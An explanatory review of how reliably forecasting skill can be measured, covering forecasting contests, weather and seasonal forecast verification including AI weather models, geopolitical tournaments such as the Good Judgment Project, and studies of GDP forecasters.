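Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if its winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning the prize is:

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − own Brier score)

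A forecaster's chance of winning now rises in direct proportion to any improvement in their Brier score, so honest forecasting is best for both their score and their chance of winning. But skill hardly affects who wins: in a field with an average score of 0.20, a forecaster who scores 0.15 is only 5% more likely to win than an average entrant.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but this can take very many questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number needed grows slightly faster than the number of entrants. Going from 30 entrants to 300 multiplies the number of questions needed by about 17. If everyone forecast honestly, picking the top scorer would multiply it by only about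 1.7. The researchers propose a compromise that needs about as few questions as picking the top scorer and keeps forecasts close to honest, but still chooses the winner partly at random.

Organisers don't seem to want lotteries. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind. They suggest reducing the noise instead, by scoring each entrant against the average forecast of the other entrants who turned out to be most accurate. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88, but an almost perfect score when compared with a good crowd that said 4%.

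They tested the method on 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in Alexander's 2023 contest. People's scores against the best crowd on some questions predicted their Brier scores on other questions better than their Brier scores on the first set did. This is good evidence that the method measures skill more efficiently. It doesn't show how people would behave if they knew they were being scored this way, and the method could penalise someone who was right to disagree with the best crowd.

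### Select a group, then test it again

The simplest remedy is to use a contest to choose a shortlist, then judge the shortlist on new questions. In the World Cup simulations, the entry with the true probabilities came first only 28% of the time, but a shortlist of the top four would have included it 66% of the time. If the field might resemble Aldous's, where the best forecasters cluster behind a few lucky ones, the shortlist should be much longer.

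The new questions are needed because luck helped to choose the shortlist, so the scores that put people on it are inflated. *Who Predicted 2023?* (Alexander, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much. Five of the top 15 from 2022, when 508 people took part, entered again the next year against about 3,300 people. On average they finished in the 88th percentile, or about 395th. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 15 in 2022 averaged about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the 88th percentile is about 1.2 above it, so the five kept roughly half of their lead. Five volunteers are too few to estimate that fraction precisely, but they were clearly better than average and had clearly been lucky in 2022.

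A retest can also identify someone whose success is less likely to be luck. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came seventh in 2022, and only four of 4,215 entries beat him the following year. He had entered a division that let people consult prediction markets and other entrants' forecasts, so his result shows skill at combining information as much as unaided judgment. Alexander suspects that most of Karger's success is repeatable, but thinks that identifying people like him takes more than one contest.

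The second set of questions should depend on different events from the first, or the same lucky guess could raise a forecaster's score twice. Giving the new questions to some randomly chosen entrants who missed the shortlist also helps, since otherwise an easy set of questions could make the shortlisted forecasters look more skilled than they are. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the geopolitical tournaments, moved each year's top performers into elite teams and tracked their performance on new questions.

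If the organisers then choose the top scorer from the retest, some of the problem returns. Among 20 equally able finalists, luck alone should still put the best score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy needs a third set of questions. Studies that compare a forecaster with "the best of several experts" have the same problem if they use the same questions to pick the best expert and to make the comparison.

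## Why is skill easy to measure in weather forecasting?

Weather forecasters make the same kinds of forecast every day for thousands of places, and can check them within days. One study by ForecastWatch, a firm that tracks forecast accuracy, covered nearly 200 million forecasts of daily high temperature at nearly 800 American locations over 12 years. A record this large makes it easy to show that a forecast beats a simple baseline, or that one forecasting system beats another. It is less useful for ranking individual human forecasters, because they differ very little in skill. Forecasts of whole seasons have no comparable record.

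### Measuring skill against a baseline

Meteorologists check forecasts against direct measurements, such as those from weather stations or balloons, or against an "analysis", a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. An analysis covers places without instruments, but it comes partly from a forecasting model, so it can favour that model's forecasts.

The choice of reference can change which forecasting centre appears to be ahead. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) assesses the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that produces global forecasts. ECMWF doesn't lead in two-day forecasts of low-level tropical winds when each centre checks its forecasts against its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error for tropical winds when the comparison uses observations.

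The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. A skill score then compares the forecast with a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the baseline)

The baseline is usually persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is, or climatology, the average for that place and time of year. If persistence is off by 5°C and the forecast by 2°C, the skill score is 1 − 2/5 = 60%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

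Figures in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) show why the baseline matters. ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts had an RMSE of 2.74°C in the US Midwest and 4.74°C in Siberia. Always forecasting the climatological average would have given errors of roughly 5.89°C and 7.07°C, the typical departures from normal in each region, so the skill scores are about 53% and 33%. Siberia's more variable weather explains only part of its larger errors. The model also tends to be too warm during Siberian cold spells, so some of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the model rather than a limit on predictability.

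A skill score can also rise because the baseline got worse. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's winter forecasts for three to four weeks ahead have recently beaten persistence by a wide margin. Persistence did badly in those winters, apparently because they had few long spells of settled weather.

### Human forecasters

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes that American forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature.

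Calibration is easy to check with this many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster says 30% on 1,000 independent days, it should rain on about 27% to 33% of them. With only 20 such days, anything from 10% to 50% would be unsurprising, so the same check would reveal only very large errors.

This shows that the forecasters were good as a group, but there is much less evidence that some were better than others. The close agreement that Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found is probably due in part to forecasters looking at the same measurements and computer forecasts.

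Even with daily feedback, small errors take years to detect. When the chance of rain is 50%, detecting a ten-point error takes about 780 questions, or about two years of daily forecasts for one town. Detecting a five-point error takes more than eight years, and a two-point error more than 50. Forecasting for several nearby towns helps less than it seems to, because the same rain often falls on all of them.

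### A gain of one day per decade

The clearest evidence of skill in weather forecasting is how far ahead the forecasts remain useful. Meteorologists often measure this with the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from normal across a map. ECMWF considers a forecast useful for placing large weather systems until the correlation drops below 0.6. Its main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 after eight or nine days. The average of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, takes about ten days.

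This range has grown steadily. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Haiden reports that errors in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above the ground have fallen by 40% since 1985.

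These gains come from better models, computers and observations, so they are evidence about both forecasting systems and how predictable the weather is. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere, but by 2015 they were almost as good, mainly because forecasters had learned to use satellite data. Much of the apparent unpredictability of southern weather came from a shortage of observations.

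Some years are easier to forecast than others, which could make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. ECMWF therefore also scores forecasts from ERA5, a system that applies one fixed version of the model to every year. ECMWF's skill at forecasting precipitation began falling in 2022, but so did ERA5's, so the weather had probably become harder to predict. More recently, the average error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone positions reached a record low of just under 150 km. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to a more predictable season.

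Researchers can also run an old and a new model on the same past dates. ECMWF compared its November 2024 upgrade with the previous version on more than 1,000 forecasts starting between June 2022 and August 2024. Because the dates are the same, both sets of forecasts are equally difficult.

Small errors in the starting conditions grow, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for global circulation.

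### Neighbouring days and places

Forecasts from successive days are not fully independent. If a model's forecast of a slow-moving storm is wrong on Monday, it may well be wrong again on Tuesday. Researchers therefore estimate an effective sample size from the correlation between the difference in two models' scores on one day and the difference on the next. Under the formula in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, a correlation of 0.5 makes the effective sample size a third of the number of forecasts.

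The actual loss in effective sample size varies. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) used forecasts from 244 starting times, which were equivalent to between 90 and 215 independent forecasts, depending on the lead time. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) spaced its 61 forecasts six days apart, and even at a lead time of 35 days they were equivalent to about 52 independent forecasts.

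Correlation between different days' weather is a milder problem than having many questions depend on one election. It fades as the days get further apart, so each additional year of forecasts adds roughly as much evidence as the one before.

Nearby places cause a similar problem. In the Brazilian study, GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, had a higher average error than ECMWF's physics model in five-day forecasts for July. The skill score showed a gap of 48%, but a test that allowed for correlated days found no significant difference (p = 0.16). The researchers prefer the skill score as "a more powerful diagnostic" because it pools 248 grid points. This seems wrong, since neighbouring points share the same weather and July had only 61 starting times, regardless of the number of points.

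### How AI models overtook physics models

Conventional weather forecasts are made by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers, while AI models learn from past weather. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained their model on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on forecasts starting from about 730 times in 2018. They compared it with ECMWF's best single physics forecast on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable such as wind speed, a height in the atmosphere and a lead time of up to ten days.

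GraphCast had a lower error on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%, or about 1,240. If the two models had been equally good, luck would produce a significant difference on about 69 targets on average. The targets are correlated, so the number could easily be far from 69, but luck is not a plausible explanation for 1,240. Most of GraphCast's losses were in the stratosphere, and without the two highest levels tested, it was significantly better on 99.7% of targets.

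A more serious worry is that squared error rewards blurry forecasts. When a storm's location is uncertain, a model can reduce its expected error by predicting a weak storm over a wide area. Lam and colleagues checked this by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its errors. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets.

There was less evidence for tropical cyclones, which are much rarer than days of ordinary weather. For storms from 2018 to 2021, GraphCast predicted cyclone tracks significantly better from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead, but not over the whole forecast range.

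More data would not settle every comparison between forecasting models. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) compared GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics model, using permutation tests that keep neighbouring days together in blocks. GraphCast performed best and the physics model worst for surface pressure and wind. For temperature near the ground, differences in the models' starting data made it unclear which model was better. These differences would recur on additional test days, so they would not average out.

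ECMWF runs its own AI model, AIFS, every day alongside its physics model. It put a single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically has 5–15% lower errors than the physics model in the medium range. For precipitation, the improvement equals half a day to a day of lead time. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but it underestimates their intensity. Haiden finds that its temperature forecasts are worse than the physics model's in mountainous areas.

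ECMWF replaced the AIFS ensemble with a second version in May 2026. Haiden and colleagues found that the AI models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data, so frequent updates may be necessary. An old record can therefore overstate an AI model's current skill, even when the record is large enough to rule out luck.

### Why seasonal forecasts are different

A seasonal forecast predicts whether the next few months will be warmer, wetter or stormier than usual. O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues point out that daily forecasting typically supplies 365 cases a year, while seasonal forecasting effectively supplies one (*Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, 2025). In 20 years of real winter forecasts from three major centres, they found a hint of improvement, but couldn't rule out that the climate had simply become easier to predict.

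Researchers get more data from hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons that a current model makes from the conditions at the time. Hindcasts show clear improvements in the tropics, and in winter over the North Pacific and North America. The improvements over Europe and Asia are patchy or absent. But hindcasts can only cover winters that have already happened, and the models in this study had only six years in common.

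One important target is the North Atlantic Oscillation, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, which strongly affects European winters. In *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation* (2026), Comer, Scaife and colleagues used the UK Met Office's model to make hindcasts of 23 winters, running 132 simulations of each. The average of the simulations had a correlation of 0.44 with the observed oscillation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.74. The forecasts might therefore explain anything from less than 1% to 55% of the variation between winters.

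An earlier version of the system scored 0.62 on 20 winters, according to slides from the Belmont Forum (2018), a group of research funders. With so few winters, the drop to 0.44 is poor evidence that the system got worse.

Comer and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of simulations would raise the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.46. By a standard approximation, estimating a correlation of 0.44 to within 0.10 would take about 250 winters.

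### The signal-to-noise paradox

In some seasonal forecasts, the average of a model's simulations predicts the real world better than it predicts the model's own simulations. This is called the signal-to-noise paradox, where the signal is what the simulations share and the noise is how they differ. If the model represented the climate correctly, the real season would resemble one more simulation, and the average should predict it only as well as it predicts the simulations.

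In the Met Office hindcasts, the average of the simulations had an estimated correlation of 0.46 with reality but only 0.31 with individual simulations. The model probably includes real influences on the winter but underestimates their effects. Comer and colleagues calculate that the signal would have to rise from 2.5 to 3.9 hectopascals, a unit of air pressure, to remove the mismatch. Forecasters should therefore expect a winter's departure from normal to be about one and a half times as large as the average of the simulations shows.

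This correction is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the 23 winters, the mismatch reversed direction 21% of the time. But the mismatch was statistically significant in years with an active El Niño or La Niña (the warm and cool phases of a Pacific climate cycle), when the forecasts are more skilful.

Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, report on a workshop where researchers disagreed about the cause of the paradox. Some suspect that models make the tropics' influence on distant weather too weak, or that they are too coarse to simulate important smaller-scale processes. A few extreme winters also strongly affect the estimates. Hindcasts covering 110 years showed signs of the paradox late in the twentieth century but not in its early and middle decades, and the sampling uncertainty was too large to establish it robustly in any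 period.

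## Why does accuracy persist in geopolitical forecasting tournaments?

Tournaments on world politics produce far fewer outcomes than weather forecasting, but they make it easier to see that some people forecast more accurately than others. Entrants differ widely in ability and effort, and they answer dozens or hundreds of short questions on many subjects. In the best-known tournament, people who did well on some questions usually did well on others, and the differences in accuracy lasted for years. Part of this persistence comes from effort and working conditions, so it isn't a pure measure of judgment.

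### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five university-based groups competed on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited their forecasters. The questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 31, 2012, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. The 199 questions that closed in the first two years stayed open for about 100 days on average, ranging from two days to more than a year.

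The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second. Accuracy earned them only a place on a leaderboard. The project randomly assigned people to work alone, see the crowd's forecasts, join a team or trade in a prediction market (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some also received about 45 minutes of training.

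The project used the doubled version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the final score was the average of the daily scores. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 30-day question that resolves as "yes". Someone who says 60% throughout scores 0.32. Someone who says 60% for 15 days and 85% for the other 15 scores about 0.18.

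After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental conditions, roughly the top 2% overall, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams. It selected new superforecasters every year. The researchers chose the 2% cutoff, and nobody has shown that forecasting ability has a sharp break there.

### How large the differences were

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. They attempted an average of 121 questions each, and their mean Brier score was 0.30. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53 (above 0.5 because some questions had more than two possible answers). The group clearly had some skill, but this baseline is weak, because anyone who knew that governments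 rarely fall in a given three months could have beaten it.

To compare people who had answered different questions, the researchers standardised the scores on each question to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The internal consistency of these scores, which measures how far different questions rank people in the same way, was 0.88 out of a possible 1.

The researchers also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, when people had tried about 15 questions on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups were an average of 0.54 units apart, and the gap lasted the full two years.

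A gap of half a standard deviation is small enough that luck can decide who scores better on any one question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, close to the historical frequency, and went lower as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams, usually among the most accurate groups, scored 1.44 on this question, slightly worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

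### Why estimates of persistence range from 0.75 to 0.18

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collect several measures of persistence from the project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives another, taken from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
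| Accuracy in one year and in the next | 0.65 |
| Leaderboard rank in the second and third seasons | 0.37 |
| Leaderboard rank in the third and fourth seasons | 0.44 |
| Rank by market earnings in the second and third seasons | 0.25 |
| Rank by market earnings in the third and fourth seasons | 0.18 |

Comparing random halves of a forecaster's record gives the highest estimate of persistence, partly because both halves come from the same period. Someone who spends an hour a day on the tournament does so in both halves. From one year to the next, people get tired or busy, and AI Impacts suggests that this explains much of the change in their accuracy. Luck in forecasting a single election or war can also affect both halves.

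Leaderboard ranks persist less, probably because of how the project calculated them. People who skipped a question received a typical score for their group, which pulled those who skipped many questions toward the middle. Converting scores to ranks also adds some noise, because when many people have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can move someone dozens of places.

The market figures show that the scoring method affects how visible skill is. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Because the project assigned volunteers to markets at random, the traders should have had about the same average ability as the other forecasters, and about the same spread. Yet their ranks were less persistent in both pairs of seasons, and on average about half as persistent.

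This is probably because earnings depend on more than accuracy. A trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to trade, so they earn nothing for being right. If a trader stakes half of their money on one question, their record mostly reflects that question, which reduces the effective sample size. Traders also compete with one another, so a mistaken price stops being profitable once enough of them notice it.

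If the whole difference comes from noise, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a market needs about two and a half times as many questions to rank people equally reliably. Markets can still be useful for forecasting, because a market can produce an accurate price without showing who made it accurate.

### How many questions make a reliable record?

The correlation between two halves of a record estimates the reliability of each half. The figure of 0.75 comes from 515 people who worked alone, with an average of 21.5 questions in each half. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a single question gives:

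r = 0.75 / (21.5 − 20.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.12

With r = 0.12, a record of about 65 questions has a reliability of 0.9. The formula usually assumes randomly selected questions and independent luck, and this estimate also assumes that people keep up the same effort. It treats everyone as having answered the average number of questions, although a few very active people raised that average. The median was 32 questions in total, and the mean was 43.

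A bigger problem is that it isn't clear which questions the scores covered. The 43 questions are those on which people forecast at least twice, but they forecast an average of 113 at least once. In their own analysis of this sample, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.74 after dividing "all questions they answered" into halves. If that means all 113, each half had about 56 questions. One question would then have a reliability of about 0.05, and it would take about 180 questions to reach a reliability of 0.9.

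The results from the 743 forecasters also suggest that the reliability of a single question is below 0.12. If their internal consistency of 0.88 describes a record of 121 questions, one question has a reliability of about 0.06, and a record needs about 150 questions to reach 0.9. The lasting gap between the 100 forecasters who did best on the early questions and the 100 who did worst also fits a value of about 0.06, if scores roughly follow a bell curve. In that case, about half of the gap on the early questions was luck.

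Sixty-five questions are probably too few, and 150 to 180 is a safer guess. IARPA asked 481 questions over four seasons, so a forecaster who answered most of them could still build a reliable record in less than two years.

### Did the elite teams hide regression to the mean?

The most famous evidence for persistence is that superforecasters' scores did not regress toward the mean for two years in a row. It is also the weakest evidence, because the superforecasters had joined elite teams, which gave them skilled and highly motivated colleagues to share news and argue with. This may have improved their accuracy enough to offset the loss of any earlier luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* acknowledges that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

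Horowitz and colleagues estimated the effect of the teams by comparing people who just made the cutoff with people who just missed it. First-year scores near the cutoff were so close that who got invited was almost a matter of chance, so any jump in second-year accuracy at the cutoff should come from the invitation. The invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standardised units (standard error 0.035). Some people declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

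An improvement of that size would be about enough to hide ordinary regression to the mean. The top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, they should lose about 0.85 of a standard deviation the next year. The standard deviation of average scores among the 743 forecasters was 0.29 units, so the expected loss is about 0.25 units. These figures come from different samples, so the closeness of the match is probably partly coincidence. But the superforecasters probably did have good luck in their first year, and the elite teams probably made up for losing it.

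This could also explain why so many superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts, citing *Superforecasting*, puts the share at about 70%. If accuracy follows a bell curve and has a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only a little over a quarter of the top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. The comparison assumes that the project used the same cutoff each year.

The rest of the evidence doesn't depend on the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left them out of their main analysis, and the 515 people behind the 0.75 figure all worked alone. Ordinary teams and training could still have inflated the internal consistency of 0.88, because many people kept the same working conditions for both years, but training accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

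### Do the best forecasters just update more often?

In the second year, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. Since the score was a daily average, anyone who followed the news had an advantage over someone who made a forecast and never revisited it. In the 30-day example, a single update halfway through improved the score by more than 40%.

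One superforecaster who had taken part from the beginning raises this objection in an online discussion, *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* This forecaster thinks top forecasters differ from the rest mainly in how often they update. Top forecasters sometimes changed their numbers a couple of days before a question closed, when the result was already clear, while the forecasts of people who had lost interest went stale. On this view, the tournament resembles a video game in which getting near the top takes skill but also far more effort than everyone else puts in.

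If late updates were the whole explanation, superforecasters would have had no advantage when a question had just opened. These are the average scores by date of forecast in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
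| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were well ahead in the first week, when their forecasts were about as accurate as those made in the last week by untrained people working alone. AI Impacts reports a similar comparison from *Superforecasting*, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The superforecasters' advantage therefore didn't depend on late updates, but these comparisons don't show how much of it came from individual ability and how much from working in an elite team.

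In a cleaner test, Atanasov and Himmelstein looked at people who worked alone. When they counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation between scores on random halves was 0.68. With only the last forecast, it was 0.83. Updating therefore makes people's scores more consistent, but most of the consistency is already present in their first forecasts. This test is also imperfect, because some people make their first forecast later than others, when the question has become easier.

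Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, adjusted for timing directly, using data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Their statistical models estimate each person's accuracy after allowing for the difficulty of each question and the time left before it resolved. In the 2018 season, they compared the accuracy of 326 volunteers on the first 94 questions to resolve with their accuracy on the other 94. The correlation was 0.36 without the adjustment for timing, and 0.36 or 0.40 with it, depending on the model. The adjustment should have lowered the correlation if differences in timing had caused the persistence, but it did not.

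The correlation of 0.36 is lower than 0.75, but these volunteers answered only about 14 questions each, or seven per half. With a single-question reliability between 0.05 and 0.12, scores on halves of that length should have a correlation of roughly 0.27 to 0.49. The result is therefore consistent with the Good Judgment Project's, even though the people and questions were different.

Effort still matters a great deal. Himmelstein and colleagues found that until 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their accuracy on later questions better than their past accuracy did. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor, ahead of both the number of forecasts and the psychological tests people took at the start.

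Forecasters are unusually consistent in how often they update their forecasts. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, update frequency on one half of a forecaster's questions had a correlation of 0.98 with update frequency on the other half, but update frequency had a correlation of only about 0.3 with accuracy. A measure can therefore be almost perfectly reliable and still predict accuracy poorly.

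Whether diligent updating should count as skill depends on what the forecaster will be doing. A score that rewards updating is a fair test for someone hired to follow a crisis for six months, but first forecasts are a better guide to how well someone will make a single judgment at a meeting.

Tournament scores can also undervalue early forecasts. Murmann and Beisemann object that averaging daily errors leaves out the timing of forecasts. The leaderboard partly corrected for this by assigning latecomers the median score of their peers for the days they had missed, but this pulls scores together and makes differences in skill harder to see.

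### Chosen questions and missing people

Forecasters could answer whichever questions they liked, but standardising scores within each question removes most of the advantage of picking easy ones.

Forecasters still benefit from knowing which subjects to avoid. A specialist on Greece who answers only questions about Greece might have an excellent record that is a poor guide to how they would do on North Korea. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out that standard scores ignore this choice of questions, and study whether good and bad forecasters choose differently.

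Specialisation probably wasn't the main reason accuracy persisted. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by region, type of answer and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the variation in performance.

The exclusions are harder to assess. The first year began with 1,593 people outside the prediction markets, and the main analysis covers fewer than half of them. Only 7% dropped out during the first year and 3% during the second, but many others didn't return for the second year or made too few forecasts. The 515 people in the later analysis are even more committed, because each had to forecast at least twice on ten or more questions.

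Excluding casual participants is unlikely to create persistence where there was none. If unlucky people gave up, those who remained would have unusually lucky early scores and should do worse later. The exclusions do affect the size of the estimates. Longer records raise the correlation between people's accuracy on one set of questions and their accuracy on another, but removing the least committed people probably narrows the spread of ability, which lowers that correlation.

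The 2019 season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition largely avoided the problem. Its 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. This made their effort much more even, and the researchers didn't need to exclude anyone for inactivity. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.54 between forecasters' accuracy on different sets of questions, with each person answering about 55 questions. Accuracy persisted even though these forecasters were less self-selected and had less freedom to vary their effort.

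### What made skill visible

The questions resolved quickly enough for forecasters to build up a record. Half of the 481 questions in the four seasons lasted 81 days or less, so a forecaster could have dozens of scored answers within a year. If each question had taken five years to resolve, the tournament would have ended before it produced a useful ranking. Because the questions covered such short periods, the results provide little evidence about long-range forecasting.

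The tournaments covered topics that had little to do with one another, so luck on one question was unlikely to carry over to others. Someone who was wrong about Assad could still be right about Greek debt or an election in Taiwan. The same people tended to do well across regions, so each new subject added evidence about their general ability.

The project also attracted people who differed widely. Anyone with a degree could enter, and someone who made one hasty forecast on each of 25 questions was paid the same as someone who checked the news every day. Such a varied group makes differences in accuracy easier to measure, so the reliability figures apply to this mixture of people and would be lower in a more selective group.

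If a tournament admitted only people who are already good, and this halved the spread of ability while the noise stayed the same, it would need four times as many questions to reach a reliability of 0.9. The optimistic estimate would rise from 65 questions to about 260, and the more cautious one from 150–180 to 600–720, which is more than IARPA asked in four seasons. Showing that superforecasters are better than typical volunteers is therefore much easier than showing which superforecaster is best.

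## Why is it hard to find a GDP forecaster who is reliably better than the rest?

Only one new GDP figure comes out each quarter, and nearly every economist forecasts it from the same public data. When a recession arrives, almost all of them are wrong in the same direction. Researchers can identify a few very bad forecasters, and there is growing evidence that the others differ in skill too, but those differences are too small for anyone to pick out the best forecaster with confidence.

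Most of the evidence comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Around the middle of each quarter, the participants, who mostly work in business, forecast output, inflation and other variables for the current quarter and the next four. The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey since 1999.

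As a group, these economists have some skill. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* found that the US participants were more accurate than the benchmarks in most cases, although their lead seems to have shrunk a lot since the economy became steadier in the mid-1980s.

### The first tests

In 1987 the economist Herman Stekler studied 24 organisations that had contributed to every round of the Blue Chip survey, another collection of American forecasts, from 1977 to 1982. He ranked them by accuracy each year and added up each organisation's ranks. If all 24 were equally good, the totals would average 75, with a standard deviation of about 17, and the best total should be about 42, the same as finishing seventh every year.

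Stekler concluded that the organisations differed in ability. Three years later, Roy Batchelor pointed out that Stekler had used the wrong formula for the variance. With the right one, the results for output and inflation were consistent with equal ability.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, point out two weaknesses of comparing forecasters by adding up their ranks. A forecaster who is usually good but occasionally makes a terrible error can still get a good total. The method also requires everyone to take part every time, which excludes most people in a long-running survey. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, describe a 2008 study whose method required such complete records that it could compare only three people.

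### Shuffling the forecasts

D'Agostino and colleagues designed a bootstrap test that avoids both problems. They first divide each forecaster's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast the same quarter. If a forecast is wrong by 3 percentage points and the average squared error is 4.5, the forecaster scores 9 / 4.5 = 2 for that quarter. A forecaster's overall score is the average over the quarters they took part in. Lower scores are better, and a typical score is 1.

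They then randomly reassign each quarter's errors among the people who took part in that quarter, so hard quarters stay hard for everyone. Each simulated forecaster joins and leaves the survey when the real one did. After 1,000 repetitions, the researchers know what the best, middling and worst scores look like when forecasters differ only in luck.

The data cover 309 forecasters between late 1968 and 2009, with an average of 20 forecasts each. Among all 309, the best scores were no better than luck would produce. This comparison couldn't have revealed much, though, because someone who takes part twice and gets lucky can score almost zero. The researchers therefore repeated the test on people who had made at least ten forecasts:

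| Forecast | Best forecaster's score | Range expected from luck |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, current quarter | 0.32 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.23 | 0.24–0.46 |
| GDP, one year ahead | 0.32 | 0.33–0.51 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.41 | 0.33–0.53 |

Two of the four best forecasters scored slightly better than the range luck would produce. The evidence of bad forecasters was much clearer. The worst score for current-quarter GDP was 6.74, while luck would produce a worst score between 1.96 and 3.36. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that some of the bad forecasters may not have taken the survey very seriously.

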